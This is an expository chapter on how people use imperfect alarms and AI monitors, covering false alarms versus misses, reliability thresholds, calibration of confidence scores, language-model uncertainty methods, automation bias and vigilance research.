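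It is still unclear why false alarms damage reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms may lower trust in the whole system. That explanation fits a warning voice better than the coloured cues. The students saw a cue before every grid and learned after every answer whether they had been right, so misses were as easy to see as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system would make them stop relying on it when it gives no alarm.

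An experiment by Gérard and Manzey in 2010, which Schuler describes, gives some support for this. When the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%, people obeyed alarms without checking about a quarter less often. Unchecked reliance fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. False alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30% of alarms, and misses had risen 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7% of silences. The two responses look about equally strong when measured by how much the errors multiplied, although people seem far more sensitive to misses when the changes are measured in percentage points.

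The students in the digit experiment also trusted the cues too little, and their own judgement made their results worse. If they had copied the weaker cues, they would have reached a d′ of 1.93, but by combining those cues with what they saw themselves, they reached between 1.46 and 1.64. With the better cues they reached between 2.05 and 2.39, when copying would have given 3.03.

### The dispute over false alarms and misses

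Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. In their experiment, students with a voice alarm prone to false alarms separated failures from normal readings less well (d′ of 2.04) than those with one prone to misses (2.61), and students with no alarm did best (3.03). In the drone experiment, pilots also did worse with the false-alarm-prone alert during busy periods, noticing 42% of failures, compared with 58% with the miss-prone alert and 92% with no alert. In quiet periods, when pilots had more attention to spare, every group noticed every failure.

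Designers still usually set thresholds low, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe found evidence for this choice in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Their 24 student pilots did a joystick task while watching a map of nearby aircraft, about half of which would come within three miles. An alert that was right about 75% of the time warned them of these conflicts. For 12 of the pilots, the alert gave 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. For the other 12, a lower threshold gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

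The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their d′ for identifying conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their error on the joystick task was about 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the joystick result to reliance on the alert, which missed fewer conflicts and so let the pilots ignore the map while it was silent. In a system that usually works, such reliance can turn into complacency. They also found a mild cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms slow people's response to later alarms. In some conditions, the pilots with more false alarms responded about a second later than the other group.

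Wickens and Colcombe say that the size of the gain in accuracy remains partly unexplained. The two thresholds came from separate experiments with different pilots, and the second alert was slightly more sensitive. Slower responses may also have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

The two sides may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the cockpit experiment, about 70% of alarms were still true at the lower threshold, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone voice. Real conflicts were also very common in that experiment. The lower-threshold alert caught 91% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 47% of safe aircraft, so if only one aircraft in 100 were on a conflict course, about 2% of its alarms would be true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to such cases and note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic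 systems may already be false.

Later evidence does not settle the matter. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did another task while using an imperfect aid. When the share of alarms that were true was 10 percentage points higher, people obeyed alarms without checking about 7 points more often. When the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher, they relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The analysis compared obeying alarms only with the share of true alarms, and relying on silence only with the share of correct silences, so it could not show whether false alarms also reduce reliance on silence.

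Schuler also ran an experiment with 125 students, who did a joystick task while an automated aid warned them of threats in drone images. They adjusted independently to the share of alarms that were true and the share of silences that were correct, as Meyer's analysis would suggest. But the groups with a higher share of true alarms had a lower share of correct silences, so it would have been hard to isolate an effect of false alarms on reliance. The evidence that false alarms weaken compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weaken reliance.

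### The 0.70 crossover

A poor alarm can be worse than none, as the drone pilots showed. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to avoid this. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid (Schuler counts 20 studies as the source). They scored most comparisons 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no clear difference. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases it got right. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

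This figure became relevant to a practical decision at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft, up to 20 minutes ahead, showed its warnings only on a secondary display. The agency wanted to put them on the main radar screen as well, but air traffic controllers generally believed that the software gave too many false or nuisance alerts. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, therefore repeated the synthesis with a finer measure, the effect size. This is the difference in average performance with and without the aid, divided by the spread of the scores. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained the line

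effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. That is close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval now ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only 2 of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate.

Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum positive predictive value but found none, because positive predictive value had no reliable relationship with the benefit of an aid. In a 2002 visual-search experiment by St. John and Manes, only 23% of an aid's alarms were true, yet people did much better with it than without. The false-alarm-prone voice did harm although 56% of its alarms were true. One plausible reason for the difference is that the people in the search experiment had no other work for false alarms to interrupt.

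Reliability is also a poor measure when departures are rare. The monitor in the opening example is right in 99% of cases, far above 0.70, yet 91% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of cases. The aviation agency had the same problem with its conflict software, which scored above 0.72 when analysts counted many correct silences, including those for aircraft that were never close to a conflict, and below 0.39 when they counted none. A developer should not treat 0.70 as a pass mark for a monitor of AI departures.

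### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

A person who ignores an alarm may look careless, but sometimes ignoring it is the sensible choice. Schuler gives a rule for a user who can obey an alarm, ignore it or check whether it is true. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. L is the loss from ignoring a true alarm, W is the waste from obeying a false one, and k is the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. (Schuler's version lists gains and penalties separately, but it gives the same result.) The average cost of each choice is:

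- ignoring: pL
- obeying without checking: (1 − p)W
- checking: k

Checking is best when p is between k/L and 1 − k/W. If L and W are equal and k is a quarter of each, the user should ignore alarms that are true less than 25% of the time, act without checking on those that are true more than 75% of the time, and check the rest.

Suppose a monitor flags an AI summary of a contract, and 9% of its alarms are true. Checking the summary takes 10 minutes, and a wrong summary causes an hour of extra work later. Ignoring the alarm is better than checking, because it adds only about 5 minutes of work on average. Discarding the summary and writing a new one would be worse than either if it wastes 40 minutes whenever the alarm is false. If a wrong summary caused ten hours of extra work, or if 49% of the alarms were true, checking would be the best choice.

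People do seem to respond to these trade-offs. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in 2014, set in a simulated chemical plant control room. When few alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, they ignored many. Once they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding, which makes sense because each minute spent checking then took more away from that task. In his own synthesis, Schuler found that people tended to switch from checking alarms to obeying them when about 70% were true. That figure is rough because the data on checking alarms came from only three articles.

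Some people match probabilities instead of following such a rule. If 70% of alarms are true, they obey about 70% of all alarms. If they cannot tell true alarms from false ones, they will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas obeying every alarm would make them right 70% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the person who spends time checking alarms is the one harmed when a true alarm is ignored. In a hospital, the nurse spends the time, but the patient suffers if the nurse ignores a true alarm. A choice that saves the nurse time may therefore be a bad one for the hospital.

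### Alarm fatigue

In a study of clinical decision support, software that advises doctors and nurses about treatment, Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. These two causes call for different remedies. If alerts are irrelevant, the hospital needs a better monitor or a higher threshold, but when there are too many, even true alerts can take more time than the staff have.

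The three Swedish emergency departments that Johansson and colleagues studied together had about 6,500 monitor alarms a day. If each took someone ten seconds (an invented figure), they would take up 18 hours of work every day. A large share were technical alarms, and in many of those cases a sensor probably had lost its signal, so that share is not a false-alarm rate. For a nurse worried about the patient, though, technical alarms were mostly interruptions. Staff seem not to have stopped listening altogether, since they still acknowledged the most severe clinical alarms fastest.

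Dismissed alarms alone do not show that staff are tired or careless. A nurse may dismiss one type of alarm for good reason, having learned that most of them are false. Another may dismiss a useful alarm because she has already heard hundreds that day. To distinguish these cases, a hospital needs to know how many of the dismissed alarms were true. Similarly, frequent approvals alone do not show that users of AI agents have approval fatigue, which means approving permission prompts without reading them.

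The rule also leaves out the fact that users who never check alarms cannot notice when the alarms become more accurate. Suppose users have learned that only 9% of a monitor's alarms are true and have stopped checking them. The model's performance then declines, and departures rise from one case in 1,000 to one in 100. The number of alarms nearly doubles, and about half of them are now true. Users who no longer check will probably think the monitor has got worse. Somebody has to keep checking a sample of the alarms, even when checking each one is not worth the time.

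## Showing degrees of doubt instead of a single alarm

A single alarm doesn't show the user the monitor's score, so a case that barely crosses the threshold looks the same as one far beyond it. A likelihood alarm conveys some of this information by sorting alarms into levels based on how probable a fault is. Other displays give a percentage, and a language model can express uncertainty in words.

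### Likelihood alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. People did a tracking task while watching four numbers and deciding whether they came from a "signal". A simulated monitor advised them on a four-level scale that ran from silence to an urgent alarm. The graded alarm could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

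The monitor from the previous section, which checked 100,000 cases including 100 departures, shows what levels can add. At its low threshold it gave 1,094 alarms, of which 9% were true. The two higher thresholds would split those same alarms into three levels:

| Level | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Orange | 21 | 90 | 19% |
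| Yellow | 14 | 899 | 2% |

Suppose again that the cases are contract summaries. A check takes 10 minutes, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and an unnecessary rewrite wastes 40 minutes. When all the alarms looked alike, the best choice was to ignore them and lose 5,700 minutes to the 95 errors. With three levels, the best choice is to rewrite after a red alarm, check after an orange one and ignore a yellow one, which reduces the lost time to about 2,350 minutes.

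Most of that saving doesn't require levels, though. Users who always obeyed a single alarm set at the highest threshold would lose 2,500 minutes. Levels are more useful when users differ, because one fixed threshold can't suit both a reader who loses ten minutes to a wrong summary and one who loses ten hours. With levels, each reader can decide which colours to act on.

An experiment that compares multi-level alarms with a binary alarm set at a low threshold therefore compares them with a weak alternative. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) describe earlier successes of three-stage alarms in this comparison, which they attribute to users responding differently to each stage and so better distinguishing true alarms from false ones. They also warn that a fourth stage may add little if users simplify their work by treating two low stages alike.

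The evidence is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, list six studies in which people did better with graded cues than with binary ones, and two that did not find this benefit. In one, by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots gained nothing from a third alert level. The other, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, is harder to classify because it did report a significant difference between the alarms.

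Alarms with several levels probably help most when the user is busy and a binary alarm would usually be false. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, users in that position either ignore the binary alarms, which harms safety, or check all of them, which takes time from other work. Alarms with levels give users the option of checking only some.

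### Calibration

An orange light leaves the exact probability open. A percentage is more precise, so it can also be wrong in a more precise way. A confidence score is calibrated if, among all answers with a stated confidence of c, a share c are right:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

If an assistant's confidence is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it marks 80% should be right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) simulated two assistants, one calibrated and one overconfident. For each question, both displayed a confidence drawn at random from between 50% and 95%. The calibrated assistant gave the right answer with exactly that probability. The overconfident one used a lower probability, drawn from between 50% and the displayed confidence. When it displayed 80%, it was right about 70% of the time.

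Suppose a model gives 200 answers, and someone later checks them all (the figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 10 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

A score can be calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. This model is right 65% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every answer 65%. To show users which answers to check, the scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The softmax scores for handwritten digits ranked answers well but were misleading as percentages.

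### Combining a stated confidence with one's own judgement

In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a series of approaches in a flight simulator with a decision aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. This second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

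Bartlett and McCarley's laboratory results are less encouraging. They asked people whether an image of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange, which was hard to judge because the split was only 52% to 48%. In half the scored trials, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first, with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew the aid's overall accuracy and that a higher number meant a more reliable answer.

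Signal detection theory gives the best result that a person and an aid can reach together if their errors are independent and each gets the right weight:

d′(team) = √( d′(person)² + d′(aid)² )

The aid had a d′ of 3, and participants working alone reached about 2. The best possible team would therefore reach about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct. In the first experiment, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by always copying the aid's answer.

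A second experiment, with new participants, left out the strength number. The aid then raised d′ by 0.55, compared with 0.48 when people could see the number. The difference could easily be due to chance, so participants seem to have made little or no use of the number. A third experiment restored it and awarded points for correct answers, but the gain was similar (0.58).

The strength number may have been part of the problem. The way Bartlett and McCarley generated it implies that 2.14 meant the aid was 99.8% likely to be right, while 0.3 meant 71%. Nobody told participants this, and few could have guessed it. Showing this likelihood as a percentage might have helped more. This is a reason to be cautious about showing users a monitor's raw score, even when it contains all the information they need.

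It remains unclear how the participants reached their decisions. They were about as accurate as they would have been if they had followed the aid on a random 93% of trials and used their own judgement on the rest, which is a form of probability matching. But they leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that strategy predicts.

McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, also gave people an aid's answer with an estimate of its certainty, and found that they combined it with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that this inefficiency grows as aids get better. People came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid because they gave its advice little weight,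 which was appropriate for such an inaccurate aid. The 96% aid improved their performance, but they still fell far short of the best possible result.

Experienced professionals have this difficulty too. Srinivasan and Thomason had medical doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms, then see the calibrated assistant's diagnosis and confidence, and then decide again. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The confidence score was equally accurate throughout, so the doctors were interpreting it in light of their recent experience with the assistant. The study did not assign trust levels at random, so this is a correlation, but it suggests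 that users weigh a displayed confidence score against their general opinion of the system.

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) provides the most direct evidence that people override signs of doubt. In the study, 175 adults tried to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, with recommendations from an image model. For some of the wrong recommendations, the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. Participants rejected only 28% of these, compared with 15% of the other wrong recommendations and 9% of the correct ones.

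Those figures pool people who saw the probabilities with people who saw only the recommendation, so the higher rejection rate may partly reflect harder pictures. Participants who watched a short video showing the probabilities tended to agree with the doubtful recommendations slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. People with stronger mathematical skills tended to agree with them less, but the effect was reliable in only one such group. Some users may read a probability as a sign of doubt, while others may simply think it makes the system look more scientific.

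### Warnings that an input is unfamiliar

Users may need a confidence score because they can fail to notice when a model is likely to be unreliable. In 2021, Chiang and Yin studied covariate shift, where the inputs differ from the training data but the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same. They found that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Making people aware that the model might perform worse on some data reduced this over-reliance, but letting them explore charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

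In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got results that look more hopeful at first. They trained a model to predict whether defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release, using only people aged 25 or over, and then tested it on younger defendants as well. On the younger defendants, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 55%. Participants also agreed with it about 10 percentage points less often on this group, and they went along with fewer of its mistakes.

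But agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so they could not have been reacting to the model. Their own judgements differed from its predictions more for the younger defendants. In a second set of court records, agreement fell reliably among people working alone, but not in two of the three groups who saw the predictions while deciding. Seeing the model's answer may have moved some people's judgements closer to it.

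Liu, Lai and Tan also tested a model that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it on longer biographies, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on shorter ones. Participants agreed with it slightly more on the short texts, perhaps because these contained too little information and they turned to the model for help. This fits Chiang and Yin's result. Cases that are unfamiliar to the model are often hard for users too, so users may especially want its help in cases where it is less reliable.

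None of these participants saw a score for how unfamiliar an input was. Park and colleagues provided one by converting an out-of-distribution detector's output into a confidence score from 0 to 100. The 95% of ordinary inputs that fell within the detector's threshold scored between 90 and 100, and any input beyond it scored below 90, down to 0 for the most unusual.

They then showed 192 online participants imaginary results from apps for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Each participant saw some results with the score and some without. The score had a medium effect on how far people trusted a result (r = 0.39, where 0 means no effect) and a smaller one on whether they would base a medical decision on it (r = 0.18). People trusted results with high scores more and those with low scores less. They also learned to predict which new inputs would score highly, and did this better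 with photographs than with recordings or movement data.

So people do respond to such a score, at least when the decision is hypothetical and the data are not their own. Whether they should depends on what the number means. Park and colleagues defined it as the model's confidence in interpreting an input, but it measures how familiar the input is. Their lung-sound model was right on only 78.5% of ordinary recordings, yet the scale is designed so that 95% of those recordings would score 90 or more. The problem is worse for inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis detector let through about nine in ten skin images from another dataset, and all the images it let through would score at least 90, although the classifier was less accurate on that dataset. A patient who took "90" to mean a 90% chance of a correct reading would be too confident in both cases.

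### Estimating a language model's doubt

A language model has no short list of classes to choose from, so its doubt is harder to measure. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

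This quantity shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.36. Developers can correct for this by averaging over the tokens, but the result still depends on wording. "The lease ends on 31 March" and "It runs until the end of March" mean the same thing, so the model may split its probability between them even when it is certain of the date.

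Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed into a detector of made-up answers in 2024, does this by meaning. A second model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ_k p_k · ln p_k

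Suppose ten answers about the lease are all worded differently. Six mean 31 March, three mean 30 June and one means 31 December, so the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten meant 31 March, it would be 0 despite the different wording. A calculation that treated each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in either case, the highest possible value for ten answers.

The method catches answers that change from one attempt to the next, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception in its training data. It also takes much more computation, because the model answers ten times instead of once.

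A probe takes less computation to run. It is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Developers train the probe on activations from many answers that they know to be right or wrong. It can then score a new answer after a single pass through the model. Like any trained monitor, a probe may be much worse at questions unlike those it was trained on, such as questions about leases if it was trained on geography.

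Developers can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate. The same model generates this estimate as text, so developers need to test its calibration as they would for any other score.

### What readers do with it

Readers form their own estimate of a language model's doubt, even without seeing a score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared such estimates with the models' internal confidence. People read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

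Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers sounded doubtful, and both gaps shrank. This is good evidence that some of the information users need already exists inside the model but confident wording hides it.

The wording of the doubt matters too. In 2024 Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some answers began with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but". People who read these agreed with the system less often and were right more often, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

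Highlighting can mark the doubtful part of an answer, whereas a phrase expressing doubt at the start applies to all of it. Two studies published in 2025 show how much the effect of highlighting depends on what the highlights mean. Spatharioti and colleagues had people use a language model to research a purchase. People relied on the model too much when it made mistakes, but colouring the numbers in its answers according to its confidence helped them find the wrong ones and make better decisions.

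Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights on computer code that a model had written. When the highlights marked the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, programmers did no better than with no highlights, probably because an improbable token in code is often just an unusual variable name. When the highlights marked the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would most likely need to edit, programmers finished faster and made more focused edits. A highlight is useful when it marks something the user should check, and a token's probability is a poor guide to that.

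### When a badly calibrated score does harm

Some designers object to confidence scores because a badly calibrated score could be worse than none. The invented table of 200 answers shows that this can happen. If, as before, a check takes 10 minutes and each uncaught error loses the user an hour, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in six.

A user who has no scores, and knows that the model is right only 65% of the time, will check all 200 answers, which takes 2,000 minutes. A user who trusts the scores will accept the 100 answers marked 90% and check the 100 marked 60%. The checks take 1,000 minutes, but 25 of the accepted answers are wrong and lose the user another 1,500, for a total of 500 minutes more than checking everything.

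An imperfectly calibrated score can still help, as long as its error doesn't lead the user to choose a worse action. If 85 of the answers marked 90% were right instead of 75, the same user would spend 1,900 minutes, less than checking everything would take. The score would still be overconfident, but the checks it led the user to skip would not have been worth making.

The comparison also assumes that a user without a score knows how often the model is wrong and acts on that knowledge. The results from Steyvers and colleagues make that doubtful. A user who finds the answers fluent and accepts all 200 would lose 4,200 minutes, so even the bad score would help. Yet a score can also increase misplaced confidence. Suresh and colleagues found that people who received more information about the model followed its recommendations more often, whether right or wrong, and were no more accurate.

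The usual remedy is recalibration. If a developer finds that answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time, the display can show 75% instead. In the example, the user would then check every answer and avoid the loss of 500 minutes. But the correction holds only for cases like the ones the developer measured. If a hospital changes its scanner, the old correction may be wrong, and the developer can't replace that correction until someone collects correctly labelled scans from the new machine.

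## Why people miss failures in systems that usually work

Warning lights and confidence scores help only users who are still checking for failures, and people who work with a reliable system often stop checking. Researchers have four explanations for the failures these people miss. The explanations are easy to confuse because each predicts that a person will overlook a visible fault, but they involve different causes and remedies.

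| Explanation | Why the person misses the failure | A remedy that fits the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Attention has declined during a long spell of watching | Shorter spells |
| Complacency | The system has worked steadily, so the person checks it less | Checks at set times, however well things seem to be going |
| Automation bias | The aid's output has replaced the person's own search | Judging the case before seeing the aid's answer |
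| Low-prevalence effect | Failures are so rare that the person stops searching early or wants stronger evidence | Regular practice on known faults, with feedback |

### Vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. Norman Mackworth imitated their job in the laboratory and published the results in 1948. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

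The double jump stayed the same throughout, so the decline came from the time spent watching. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, note that 15 minutes can be enough to produce such a decline. Sustained attention is hard and stressful, and people take breaks from it, sometimes without moving their eyes. Casner and Schooler looked for such breaks in 18 experienced pilots who flew an arrival into New York in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers stopped the pilots from time to time to ask what they were thinking about. Some were thinking about something other than the flight, but Mumaw and Billman report that pilots could hold off such thoughts when they expected a short, important period of monitoring.

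### Complacency

In experiments with 40 people, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people who had watched for equally long differed in what they caught. A vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, cannot explain that difference. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design and its use with 24 adults.

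Each participant did a joystick task and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while an automated monitor watched four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block, and the monitor caught and corrected most of the malfunctions. When it missed one, it gave no warning and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press a key. For half of the participants, the monitor's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of 16 for the others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels.

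At first, the two groups caught malfunctions at about the same rate. After the fourth block, people with the variable monitor caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant monitor stayed far below that. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review put the averages at 82% and 33%. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the monitor off. The constant-monitor group improved but never caught up with the other group.

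Whether the constant monitor caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no detectable difference. People seem to have relaxed because the monitor performed consistently, even when it performed poorly. But with about six people at each reliability level, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether the monitor's reliability was constant or varied. Complacency in this sense therefore depends on how people divide their attention when they have other work. Neville Moray objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should check, since constantly checking a dependable system is wasteful. The participants also had instructions to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks. But both groups had the same instructions, and those with the constant monitor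 did no better at those tasks, so they apparently gained nothing by checking less.

### Automation bias

People can overlook a problem because an aid did not report it. If the aid gives instructions, they can also follow a wrong one without checking it or despite evidence against it. Skitka, in *Automation*, calls the first an omission error and the second a commission error.

She had 80 students do a simulated flying task for a little over an hour. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

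Students without the aid overlooked an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it overlooked 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Warning users that a system is imperfect may therefore do little.

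Overall, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid's advice was right for 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have done about as well as the average student who had both the aid and perfect gauges.

Omission errors are hard to distinguish from complacency, and some researchers treat the two as one problem of attention. Commission errors are easier to distinguish because the person acts on an instruction that other evidence contradicts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people who check less make more of these errors. Some people still go wrong after opening the information that would have shown them the mistake. Training about the bias, practice with failures and prompts to verify have had little success. More accurate software reduces the total number of errors but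 makes clinicians even less likely to catch those that remain.

### Automation bias with medical AI

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures from radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

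Those drops of 36 to 60 points overstate the damage from wrong advice, because correct advice had probably raised the scores on the other mammograms. Measuring the damage fairly would require the same radiologists to rate the same images without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, often enough that a careful radiologist might have become suspicious.

A language model can have the same effect, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* notes from a randomised trial with physicians. In one such trial, by Qazi and colleagues in 2025, 44 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half saw the advice unaltered, and half saw advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with the unaltered advice and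 73% with the altered. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases fell by roughly 23 percentage points.

Fluent, confident language might make automation bias worse than an older aid's terse warning would. *Augmentation or erosion* describes this as plausible but reports finding no direct test of it. A proper test would give people the same wrong advice in both forms.

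### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare things when no aid is involved. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People searching for something rare mostly shift their decision threshold, in the terms of signal detection theory. They stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Habit may also explain part of the effect. A person who has pressed "nothing there" dozens of times in a row can press it again before registering what they saw. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, the increase in misses largely disappeared.

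Even experts who take their time can miss more problems when problems are rare, and habit is a poor explanation for this. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

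When an AI system improves, its errors become rarer and so harder for a reviewer to catch. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, if a system is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer would miss 16% of the errors, and 1.6 errors per 100 cases would get through. If a better version is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer would miss 30% of the errors, but only 0.3 errors per 100 cases would get through.

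Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate how well people catch errors in systems that rarely fail. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and the most reliable of the gauge monitors missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. A user who encounters one error a month will probably catch a smaller share of errors than those participants did.

### Bainbridge's argument

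In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined several of these problems into one argument about industrial control rooms. Her paper, "Ironies of Automation", reasons roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.
3. People cannot watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens.
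4. Taking over requires skills and knowledge that fade without use.
5. It also requires a current picture of the process, and an operator who has not been controlling it needs time to build one.
6. Takeovers tend to come in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than ordinary operation does.

Automation therefore leaves people with duties it has made them less able to perform. The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also saw that people still have to keep watch when a system has an alarm, since somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

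The claim about watching is too strong. Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps in their last half-hour, and people whose only task was to watch the four gauges did very well. A control-room operator who also has paperwork to finish has a harder job than either group.

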